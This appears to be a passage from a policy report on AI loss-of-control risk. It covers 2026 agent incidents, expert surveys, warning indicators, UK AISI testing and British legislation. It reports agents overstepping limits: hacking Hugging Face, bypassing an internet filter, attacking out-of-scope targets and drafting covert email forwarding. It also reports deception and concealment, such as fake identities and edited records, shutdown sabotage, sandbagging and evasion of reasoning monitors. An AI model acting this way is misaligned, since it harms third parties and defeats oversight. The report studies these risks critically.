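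These cases make it harder to blame the Hugging Face attack on one careless company. AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, mentions other cases at OpenAI, including agents that used an old wiki to communicate and agents that tried to upload malicious software to a public repository. The UK AI Security Institute has published a report on unsanctioned behaviour by agents during its own cyber tests. The sceptics point out that most of these incidents happened in testing, but the Australian agent was doing ordinary research.

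The most recent disclosure, on 18 November, concerned an incident a few weeks earlier. The Hindustan Times reported that an OpenAI agent, after a reset of its working memory, wrote scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them. OpenAI suspects, but is not certain, that the behaviour came from training models to resist prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in material an agent reads. If so, a safety measure produced a new kind of unsafe behaviour.

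### What the companies did unasked

OpenAI stopped ExploitGym on 20 July, and on 25 July it ended all training and use of the research model behind the attack and of models derived from it. In August it announced a wider two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. According to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it held back its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August. On 31 August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that his company had delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

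On 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI resumed its largest run, an agent in a training run got past an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, testing and tool use involving its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

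These decisions are evidence against the idea that competition prevents a leading company from stopping. OpenAI gave up training time and a planned release while its rivals were still working. But it acted after its agents had caused harm or escaped their limits, and the first pauses were short. OpenAI said it would resume training after the September pause once it was confident that it had additional safeguards. It had also been confident enough to restart its tests on 7 July, the day before the agents built the message board from which they attacked Hugging Face.

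## What officials and forecasters believe, and what would change their minds

Many people who work in US national security were worried about losing control of AI before Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July 2026 that it had been broken into. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, surveyed 111 of them between 30 April and 15 July. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that 87% of the respondents had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service. They included retired generals, senior diplomats and former White House staff.

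### The practitioners' answers

When IST asked for the probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, the median answer was 33%. The middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%, and 87% of respondents gave at least 10%. DiMolfetta's headline used the 10% threshold, which shows how common the worry was but not how much respondents disagreed.

Part of the disagreement may come from the phrase "outside human control", which could mean that nobody can direct an agent for a few days or that humans lose control permanently. The July break-in fulfilled the forecast under the first meaning, in the week the survey closed, but nothing like the second has ever happened.

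The same people were much less worried about human extinction, and a majority put the chance that AI would cause it within 50 years below 1%. Someone who put the chance of losing control at 33% and the chance of extinction at 1% would expect at most one loss of control in 33 to lead to extinction. On a third question, 26% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10% that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050.

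They were also more concerned about misuse by adversaries than about loss of control. When they ranked the threats that AI poses to US national security, 72% put misuse by adversaries in their top three, 51% put automated disinformation there, and 39% chose people gradually ceding agency to AI systems. That last option is the closest to the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

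IST also asked how much risk of catastrophe society should accept in exchange for the benefits of leading in AI. Of the respondents, 35% set the limit below 1%, 12% would accept 20% or more, and 24% were too uncertain to name a limit. In its summary, IST calls it striking that 61% of those who answered both questions put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they found acceptable. But only 56 people gave usable answers to both, so the 61% is 34 people, or 31% of the whole sample. A heading in the appendix states that most experts place the risk above their own threshold, but only 45% of the 56 put it in a higher range than their limit, while 16% put it in the same range.

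The respondents do not represent US officials in general, because IST recruited through its professional networks and asked participants to suggest others. It sent 350 invitations, and people who already cared about AI risk were probably more likely to accept. Of the respondents, 85% worked on AI risks or opportunities as part of their jobs. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the survey, also runs a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. IST says its supporters do not determine its conclusions, and a campaigner would have wanted higher figures for extinction. Still, the 33% is best read as the view of a well-informed group with a particular interest in the subject.

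### Whether anyone could act on a warning

Of the respondents, 39% were confident that reliable signs would appear before an AI system with human-level abilities in every domain, and 39% were sceptical. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues conclude that even if a sign of losing control appeared, no institution has a mechanism for acting on it. They base this on written comments from what they call a "smaller but insistent group", not on a vote.

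This may still be the survey's most useful finding. Former officials know whether their old department had a plan for AI escaping control, even if they have no special knowledge of whether that will happen in 2034. In their comments, respondents described a lack of thresholds, legal guidelines and procedures for turning an identified risk into a decision. One respondent expected there to be signals but doubted that officials were "sufficiently prepared for the larger event".

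The multiple-choice answers support the same conclusion. Asked about the biggest gaps in defending against AI threats, 59% of respondents chose speed of response, 48% chose legal and regulatory frameworks, and 38% chose coordination between government and companies. About three-quarters rated model testing as effective against catastrophic risk, more than for any other measure. Yet respondents wrote that the government cannot test or verify AI systems independently and has to rely on what vendors tell it. They rated international coordination lowest, although a government needs it to deal with systems that other countries develop.

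Only 42 people, mostly cybersecurity specialists, answered a question about whether operators could regain control of an AI system that exceeded its intended scope in cyberspace. None were highly confident, and 28% were somewhat confident. Another 26% were not confident or thought it might be impossible, and 48% said it depended entirely on how the system was built. The July incident fits this last answer fairly well, since OpenAI could shut its agents down once it recognised them.

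### Forecasts of extinction

The best-known surveys about extinction are older. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) studies how well people predict events, and lent two of its staff to the IST survey. In 2022 it held a tournament on existential risk for experts on particular dangers and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, discussed the results in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The median expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%, about an eighth as much. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a hundredfold gap from the same tournament, but they are comparing the more pessimistic experts with the more optimistic forecasters.

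A much larger survey, the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) by the research group AI Impacts, drew answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that they gave a median probability of about 5% to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Among the 68% who thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, 48% still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

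The table sets these figures beside those from the practitioner survey and a smaller FRI study.

| Who answered | Event | Deadline | Answer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National security practitioners, 2026 | AI operates outside human control | Ten years | Median 33% | Tkeshelashvili and colleagues |
| The same practitioners | AI-caused catastrophe kills over 10 million | 2050 | 26% of them gave 10% or more | Tkeshelashvili and colleagues |
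| The same practitioners | AI causes extinction | 50 years | A majority gave less than 1% | Tkeshelashvili and colleagues |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | None | Median 5% | *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* |
| Experts, 2022 | AI causes extinction | 2100 | Median 3% | 80,000 Hours |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction | 2100 | Median 0.38% | 80,000 Hours |
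| "Concerned" experts, published 2024 | AI causes an existential catastrophe | 2100 | Median 20% | Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues |
| "Sceptical" forecasters, published 2024 | AI causes an existential catastrophe | 2100 | Median 0.12% | Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues |

The security practitioners' 33% in the fourth column is for an event that people might survive and even reverse, so it doesn't show that they are the most worried group. When IST asked them about extinction, most gave answers well below those of the concerned experts. The catastrophe in the second row could also leave more than 99.8% of humanity alive.

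The concerned experts' 20% also covers the whole period to 2100, so a minister planning for the next decade cannot use it as it stands. Spread evenly, it would amount to less than 3% in any ten-year period, though the experts may well not expect the risk to be even.

Small changes in wording can also change the answers a lot. AI Impacts put different versions of its extinction question to different researchers, and the share who gave at least a 10% chance varied from 38% to 51%. The higher figure came from a version that asked only about extinction caused by people being unable to control AI. That is one of several ways AI might cause extinction, so it should have received a lower probability. Researchers also expected machines to have an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but did not expect all occupations to be fully automatable until 2116, though the two achievements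 are nearly the same.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that critics underestimate how robust the survey's methods are. That may be true of how it found its respondents, but even a good sample of people can give inconsistent answers about events that nobody has experienced. FRI found a much bigger effect in a survey published in 2023. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered with a percentage, but about 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, when they had to answer in the form "1 in X". IST's result for extinction is also vague, because "less than 1%" could mean 0.9% or one in a million. These problems support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that such numbers are too unreliable to base policy on. They are an equally good reason not to treat the superforecasters' low figures as proof that the danger is negligible.

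### Two groups who could not persuade each other

FRI then tried to find out why informed people disagree so much. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration among 22 people, in which opponents worked together to locate the source of their dispute. The concerned group consisted entirely of experts and the sceptical group mainly of superforecasters. The median probability they gave for an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% in the concerned group and 0.12% in the sceptical group.

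The participants looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. FRI wanted questions that would have an answer by 2030, so that nobody had to wait until 2100 to learn who was right. One of the best was whether METR or a similar evaluator would conclude by then that leading AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. But the researchers expected the answer to one of their top questions to narrow the roughly 20-point gap by only about one percentage point. Neither group moved much towards the other during the study. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) later presented the study as an exploration of the limits of the method.

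The question about METR remains open in 2026, though there is now evidence on parts of it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face acquired resources but never ran independently of OpenAI's computers. The minimal rogue deployment that METR considered plausible in the spring also falls short of one that could survive an attempt to shut it down.

The groups disagreed much less about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing within the next thousand years. Much of their dispute was therefore about whether such a catastrophe could happen this century. People who expect the danger to arrive slowly also expect to have time to notice it and respond, so disagreement about timing leads to disagreement about whether governments need emergency measures now.

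*Why They Disagree* (2025) reached a similar conclusion by analysing the arguments that prominent optimists and pessimists had made on the *Lex Fridman Podcast*. The two sides differed mainly over causes and predictions, and less over morals. If that is right, evidence should eventually settle much of the argument. It would not settle the policy, because people who agreed on how likely disaster is could still differ on how much risk to accept, as IST's respondents did.

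### How one observation moves different beliefs

Bayes' rule describes how far a piece of evidence should change someone's mind. It is simplest with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the danger is real ÷ probability of the evidence if it is not)

Suppose an incident is three times as likely to happen if the danger is real as if it isn't. A sceptic who starts with a 0.1% chance that the danger is real has odds of 1 to 999. The incident raises them to 3 to 999, or about 0.3%. Someone who starts at 20% has odds of 1 to 4, which the incident raises to 3 to 4, or about 43%.

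Both people have reasoned correctly from the same evidence, yet the gap between them has grown from about 20 percentage points to about 43. This helps to explain why incidents can leave the two sides sounding further apart. The sceptic would need five independent observations of the same strength to reach about 20%, where the other person began, and by then the other would be above 98%. Real incidents are seldom independent. Two break-ins by models that a company trained in the same way may provide little more evidence than one.

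People rarely agree that the ratio is three. Someone worried about takeover might think that an incident like July's had a 60% chance of happening if AI is on a dangerous course and a 20% chance if it is not. A sceptic might accept the same facts about the attack but put the second figure at 50%, because impossible tasks and weak security would have produced a break-in anyway. The ratio is then only 1.2, and even someone who started at 20% should move no higher than 23%.

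A worried person who accepts these numbers should also worry less when no such incident occurs. If the incident had a 60% chance of happening in a dangerous world and a 20% chance in a safe one, it had a 40% chance of not happening in the dangerous world and an 80% chance of not happening in the safe one. A summer without such an incident should then have lowered a 20% belief that the world is dangerous to about 11%.

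The most informative research therefore bears on the ratio. Attacks almost disappeared when OpenAI repeated the July test under more ordinary conditions, which supports the sceptics. But OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded cheating. This supports the worried side, because the same training could produce similar behaviour elsewhere.

### Signs to watch for

Five months before the break-in, IST had proposed a way to organise such evidence. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) adapted the "indications and warning" method that US intelligence agencies developed after the Second World War to anticipate attacks. Analysts decide in advance which indicators to look for, such as unusual troop movements. Evidence that one of these is happening is called an indication. Fixing the list beforehand makes it harder to explain away each new event, or to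 treat every event as a sign of catastrophe.

They chose seven indicators, which are defined in the first column of the table. For each indicator, the other two columns give one finding that would be more likely if the worried side were right and one that would be more likely if the sceptics were.

| Indicator | Would favour the worried side | Would favour the sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming: covertly pursuing an unwanted aim while appearing to obey | Models from several developers behave worse when nothing suggests that anyone is watching | Behaviour in unannounced checks matches behaviour in known tests |
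| Manipulation: exploiting susceptible people or weak oversight | Agents in ordinary use pressure or recruit people to gain access that nobody approved | Models mislead users only where training rewarded high user ratings, and stop when developers change the reward |
| Deception: causing false beliefs by misstatement or omission | False reports survive training against them and become harder to detect in more capable models | Independent audits find fewer false reports with each new model |
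| Self-preservation: avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement | Models resist shutdown despite clear orders, even when continuing would not help their task | Resistance disappears once the instructions give shutdown priority |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition: obtaining access, money, data or computers beyond set limits | Agents keep what they took after the task ends, or run on machines their developer does not control | Agents take only what helps with the task, and ordinary access limits stop them |
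| Goal misgeneralisation: competently pursuing the wrong aim in new situations | The wrong aims of more capable models increasingly involve gaining control | More varied training removes the wrong aims |
| Drift: gradual loss of safe behaviour after release | Safety declines through ordinary updates, or systems change their own training without a record | Repeated tests of released models find that safety holds or improves |

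Both sides can cite the existing evidence on shutdown. Palisade Research gave OpenAI's o3 model tasks and arranged for the computer to shut down partway through. In 79 of 100 early trials, the model sabotaged the shutdown script. Clearer instructions that shutdown took priority made sabotage rarer, as a sceptic would expect, but some models still did it. It is hard to tell from this experiment whether the models were trying to survive or just to finish the task, so a better one would give the model nothing to gain by continuing.

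Scheming is harder to test for, because a model may recognise the test. OpenAI and Apollo Research found that models behaved less covertly when they were aware of being evaluated, which makes a good result weaker evidence of honesty. If an honest model passes a test 95% of the time, and a scheming model that recognises the test passes 90% of the time, a pass should hardly change anyone's mind about which kind of model it is. Unannounced checks on models in real use would be more informative, but the companies control access to most of the data.

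The evidence on deception is mixed. The coding agent that wiped a company's database in 2025 also created more than 4,000 fake user records to hide what it had done, and falsely claimed that nobody could restore the data. But OpenAI's GPT-5 was less deceptive than o3 and more likely to admit failure, which suggests that developers can sometimes reduce deception through training.

Average test results may miss manipulation entirely. In one experiment, models learned to manipulate susceptible users even when they made up only 2% of the total, and behaved properly with everyone else. An evaluator who tested such a model on 20 randomly chosen users would have about a two-in-three chance of including no susceptible ones.

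Goal misgeneralisation is the easiest failure to demonstrate in a simple system. Researchers trained a program on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin to the middle, the program ignored it and ran to the right. It had learned to reach the end of the level rather than the coin, and no test with the original layout could have revealed the mistake. This program is harmless, so the example shows that the failure can happen but not whether it would be dangerous in a more capable system.

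The February paper says all seven indicators had already appeared, but it does not link one of them, unauthorised resource acquisition, to any of the 11 groups of cases it describes. The July attack later provided a clear example. One of the more useful things to watch now is whether agents go on to hold such resources for purposes beyond their task.

### Five levels above normal

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also proposed a warning scale, modelled partly on Britain's terrorism threat levels:

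- At Level 0, AI systems operate normally and nobody has observed any of the indicators.
- Level 1 means that they have appeared only in research or controlled tests.
- Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, or several studies that point to the same indicator.
- At Level 3, incidents show a consistent pattern across different uses, or one system shows two or more indicators together.
- Level 4 involves widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment or measurable harm.
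- At Level 5, control has broken down, corrections do not work and the harm is on a large scale.

They took no position on which level applied in February, and their criteria would make it hard to decide. They describe the database deletion as isolated and quickly contained, which suggests Level 2. But they also find deception, self-preservation and scheming in the incident, and the agent concealed its actions and did measurable harm, all of which belong to Level 4. The July attack is just as hard to place, because it started in a controlled test, which fits Level 1, but ended with concealment and harm in another company's working systems. The scale combines where something happened, how often it happens and how bad it was, and an incident can rank high on one of these and low on another.

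A government could fix this by scoring them separately and naming a body to set the level. It would also have to decide what officials must do at each level, because the proposal does not yet tie its levels to particular government actions. Without that, an announcement of Level 3 would leave officials with a warning and no procedure for acting on it, as IST's respondents described.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that by Level 4 the dangerous systems may already be in wide use, and that AI may act faster than people can respond. Useful measures would therefore have to start at Level 2 or 3, when the evidence might be one or two ambiguous incidents. Two incidents, each with a likelihood ratio of three, would raise a sceptic's estimate from 0.1% to only about 0.9%, so a government that waited for sceptics to be convinced would probably act too late if the worried side were right.

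## The UK AI Security Institute and government testing

The former officials IST surveyed valued model testing highly but doubted that the US government could do it independently. Britain has built one of the largest government bodies for this work, the AI Security Institute (AISI). It has more than 100 technical staff and tests leading models, often before their public release, but it cannot stop a company from releasing a model.

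### From safety to security

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. Thian's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* calls it the first publicly backed institute of its kind. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. He wanted it to concentrate on risks such as AI helping people develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or commit fraud, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. The institute gained a criminal misuse team, which works with the Home Office, and closer ties with defence scientists and the National Cyber Security Centre. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

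Kyle's examples were about people misusing AI, but he also said the institute's work would not change. A month later AISI published its plans for research on both misuse and loss of control, and it still studies whether models can copy themselves, manipulate people and evade control. The announcement of the new name also included an agreement with Anthropic to help the British economy grow, so the government was seeking business from a company whose models it tests.

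AISI says it receives £66 million a year and has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing power. Before the October 2026 Budget, the government promised AISI another £120 million, as The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported. AISI's American counterpart receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's annual funding, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

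The institute is now part of the Cabinet Office, according to its official page, *AI Security Institute*. It is a research organisation with no regulatory powers. Developers let it test their models under voluntary agreements.

### How a government test works

A test begins when a developer gives AISI access to a model. Companies usually run their models with classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous requests. The developer lets AISI switch these off to measure the most the model can do. To test the safeguards themselves, AISI leaves the classifiers on and tries to get past them.

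AISI's red team, which plays the part of attackers, took about six hours to get hacking tips from a new version of ChatGPT, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times profile that appeared in The Indian Express. The team reports its findings to the company, which tries to fix the weakness. The time AISI needed to find a general way around a model's rules rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models. But AISI could still get past the safeguards of every system it had tested, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

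AISI measures hacking ability with 95 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. It also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent must carry out a long attack from start to finish. Staff give the agent an objective, specify which machines it may attack and hide a flag for it to retrieve, as in ExploitGym. They run each model several times and record how often it succeeds, how long it takes and what the computing costs.

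The developer sees AISI's test results and may then improve its safeguards, delay the release or carry on as planned. AISI also works with Britain's security agencies, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) may warn other organisations to strengthen their defences. Neither the developer nor the NCSC is required to act. AISI publishes much of its research, sometimes quickly. It released its findings on Anthropic's Mythos six days after the company announced the model.

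### Copying and hacking

To copy itself beyond its developer's control, a system would need to get hold of its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), obtain computing power, start the copy and keep it running. In 2025 AISI published RepliBench, a set of tests for such abilities. Success on individual steps can exaggerate a model's ability to complete the whole process. As an illustration, if a model managed each of those four steps 60% of the time and the steps were independent, it would complete all four in about 13% of attempts.

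According to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, AISI reported in December 2025 that models showed early signs of abilities linked to autonomy, but only in tightly controlled experiments, and that none had behaved harmfully or spontaneously. AISI's own tests produced the first case of such behaviour about seven months later.

AISI's cyber range The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a weakly defended company network. In spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed all 32 steps in two of ten attempts. It was the second model to complete the whole attack. If every step were equally hard and independent, a 20% success rate would mean the model completed each step about 95% of the time. At 99% per step, it would complete the whole attack in about 72% of attempts. Small improvements in reliability at each step can therefore cause a sudden jump in success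 rates on long tasks.

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger defences and no deliberately planted route in. AISI expected no model released in 2026 to solve it, but announced on 1 December that two had. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

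### The tests of July 2026

In July 2026 AISI was comparing a new range with an existing one. It ran seven models 122 times in total, with classifiers off, and gave the agents internet access so they could download tools. According to OpenAI, the instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as off limits. They did not specifically forbid the agents to use the internet for anything else.

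On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its systems. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of the runs, agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
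| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It used several fake identities to press a maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. An agent also left messages offering to cooperate with others working on the same task, and later agents used accounts it had left behind. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

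The table is a poor guide to how often these models would misbehave elsewhere, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort and the runs were not independent, with some agents using what others had left. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible within the agent's limits, but in others the agent exceeded them even though it had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

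Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no filters had attacked real targets. AISI had made such attacks easy, but nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone, and the other models rarely or never did anything similar in the same tests.

The incident also shows that a government tester can cause the kind of event it is looking for. On 21 July, a week before the alert, AISI had published its finding that models cheated in all of its cyber evaluations. It admits that it did not reconsider open internet access quickly enough as models improved. It also had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran, and the unsanctioned activity had been going on since 25 July when the alert came. AISI has since begun to restrict internet access, add monitoring that can block an action immediately, and check that agents can solve each task in the intended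 way. It also plans an independent review with METR.

### The tests of GPT-6 Astra

AISI then tested GPT-6 Astra for similar behaviour before OpenAI released it, this time with simulated targets. With its classifiers off, Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, planting malicious code in software that other people would use. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). After AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed attacks on other targets.

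Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. Asking makes an agent safer only if a person answers, and Astra received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval even when it had worked out that no person had written the reply.

OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports more favourable results from the company's own tests, in which Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. The two findings can both be true, because AISI tested one kind of misconduct under unusual conditions. A model also needs skill to complete an attack, so part of the rise from 6.3% to 29.2% may reflect greater ability rather than a greater willingness to break rules. That would not make the model less dangerous, and it would mean that the consequences of a model's worst behaviour can grow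 even as its developer improves its average behaviour.

### What a test cannot show

AISI considers "simulation awareness" the main limitation of its Astra results. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, as OpenAI and Apollo Research found, but it may also behave worse, because attacking a pretend company harms no one. The Astra figures could therefore be too high or too low. AISI has the same difficulty with the July tests, since it cannot be certain when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

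Hiding the signs of a test is hard. In April 2026 AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in an isolated environment and tried to remove clues that it was being tested. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. A model might also deliberately do badly so that testers underestimate it, which is called sandbagging. AISI has tested ten methods of detecting sandbagging.

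Success in a simulation may not carry over to real networks either. Zero Energy had no security team to respond to the intruder, and AISI had turned off a standard Windows protection because it did not work well in the simulation. A mistake in the network's configuration also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the result did not prove that AI could evade a capable security team or reliably break into any well-defended organisation. He also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

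Failing to find a danger is even weaker evidence. The five models that showed no misconduct in July were tested in 44 runs in total. If they all had the same underlying rate of misconduct, this result would be consistent with a rate as high as about 7%. A rate of one in 10,000 would be too low for a test of this size to detect, but it would still produce 100 cases in a million uses.

A test can also end too soon. GPT-6 Astra's median time to solve Zero Energy was 42.6 hours. If AISI had stopped each run after 40 hours, it would have recorded at least half of the successful runs as failures. For this reason, AISI treats its results as minimum capabilities. It has also found that giving agents more computing power changes what they appear able to do.

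Testers also tend to look for what has already gone wrong. AISI found past incidents a valuable guide to testing Astra, but it says discovering new kinds of failure before they happen remains an urgent, unsolved problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also acknowledges that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

### The case for looking inside the model

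Most of these limits arise because AISI judges models by what they do. It can also read their chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. But OpenAI reports that Astra-class models could evade monitoring of this reasoning when testers instructed them to. OpenAI had seen no evidence that the models hid their reasoning inside unrelated text. Even so, reading the chain of thought works only while models write their reasoning openly, which makes it a weak basis for judging more capable models.

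White-box testing, which examines a model's internal activity, might help. Testers could look for internal signs that a model has recognised that it is being tested, and in principle suppress those signs to see whether its behaviour changes. They could also check whether a model that fails a task is really trying. AISI has published work on white-box methods since 2025. But these methods are still immature, and a tester who found no sign of a hidden aim could not be sure that the model had none.

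White-box testing needs access to the weights, which companies have good reason to guard against theft. AISI could avoid holding a copy by working on the company's premises. Prime Minister Andy Burnham suggested something similar on 30 November, when he told MPs that independent experts should check how developers manage risks and could be embedded in their laboratories, according to the transcript Liam Byrne MP published as *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). Experts inside a company could also examine training records and how its staff use unreleased models, which outside testers cannot see.

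### Finding a danger without the power to stop it

AISI tested Astra before its release and found that the model attacked out-of-scope targets far more often than earlier models. OpenAI published the model's system card on 3 September, and AISI published its results on 28 September. The findings may not have justified delaying the release, since AISI noted that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block such attacks. But the decision was OpenAI's alone, and AISI would have had to persuade the company to delay even if it had found something much worse.

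Persuasion can work. Companies fix weaknesses that AISI reports, and OpenAI shelved a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own tests. Legal power would matter most when a delay would be expensive and the company disagrees about the danger, because that is when it has the least reason to listen.

AISI could also lose access to the models it tests. In September 2026 it disclosed that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to the company's Mythos 5.1 model. The White House had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US government had reviewed them. By 12 October AISI was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Asked whether the access would last, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence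 of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

This dependence could also make AISI reluctant to embarrass the companies. It has shown no sign of that so far, since it has published unflattering results about both Anthropic and OpenAI. But outsiders would struggle to tell if it had softened a report to keep its access.

By the four tests of credibility, AISI gives Britain unusually good detection, but only of what companies let it examine. It has no power of its own. Its reach abroad depends on American companies and the US government cooperating, and Britain's commitment is untested because its government has never had to decide whether to stop a model.

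A power to block releases would only partly solve the problem, because Britain, like Australia, has little control over what companies do in their own tests abroad. But ministers could require testing during development as a condition of access to the British market, which would address more of the danger than a veto just before release.

### British legislation

Ministers have moved towards legislation but have not yet committed to a law on frontier models. In August 2026 Narayan said he would consider making companies submit to tests before deployment if that became necessary, according to ITPro's *Reports: UK could consider regulation amidst growing 'rogue AI' concerns*. In September Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech on 12 October,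 promised to "legislate wherever necessary". He recalled that early laws protecting children in factories achieved little until 1833, when the state created an inspectorate to enforce them. Britain's position on AI is the reverse, because it has inspectors but no law for them to enforce.

The nearest thing to such a law is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was before the House of Lords in October. It sets security rules for essential services such as hospitals, energy and water, and extends them to data centres and managed IT providers. They would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours or face fines, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). In October, Narayan said the government was looking at changes to cover loss of control, including ways to report serious AI incidents and near misses.

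Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, pointed out that these plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She told ITPro (*UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*) that the duty to report might fall only on the victims of an incident. Such a duty would have done little to help the Australian government, which learned that an agent had entered its portal only when OpenAI emailed it.

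A more radical proposal is the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the MP Alex Sobel introduced in September and the campaign group ControlAI drafted. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the bill would ban any AI system that could seriously damage national security because it was able to neutralise or circumvent the human authorities responsible for it. The state would also monitor and restrict the "precursors" of such systems. The definition comes close to describing loss of control, but the ban would be hard to enforce. AISI could not safely test whether a system could overpower the authorities by letting it try, so enforcement would depend on choosing precursors that officials could measure. Private members' bills like this one also rarely become law without the government's support.

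On 29 November AISI wrote to Prime Minister Burnham that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, though this was "highly uncertain". It added that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to Head Topics' *UK PM Burnham warns AI could outpace human control* (2026). Burnham responded the next day by publishing the letter and announcing a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

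The measures that followed were still mostly requests. Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help in evaluating their models. He wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" under which humans keep control of AI, developers report incidents quickly and independent experts check their work. The leaders' summit is not until November 2027, and Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait that long.

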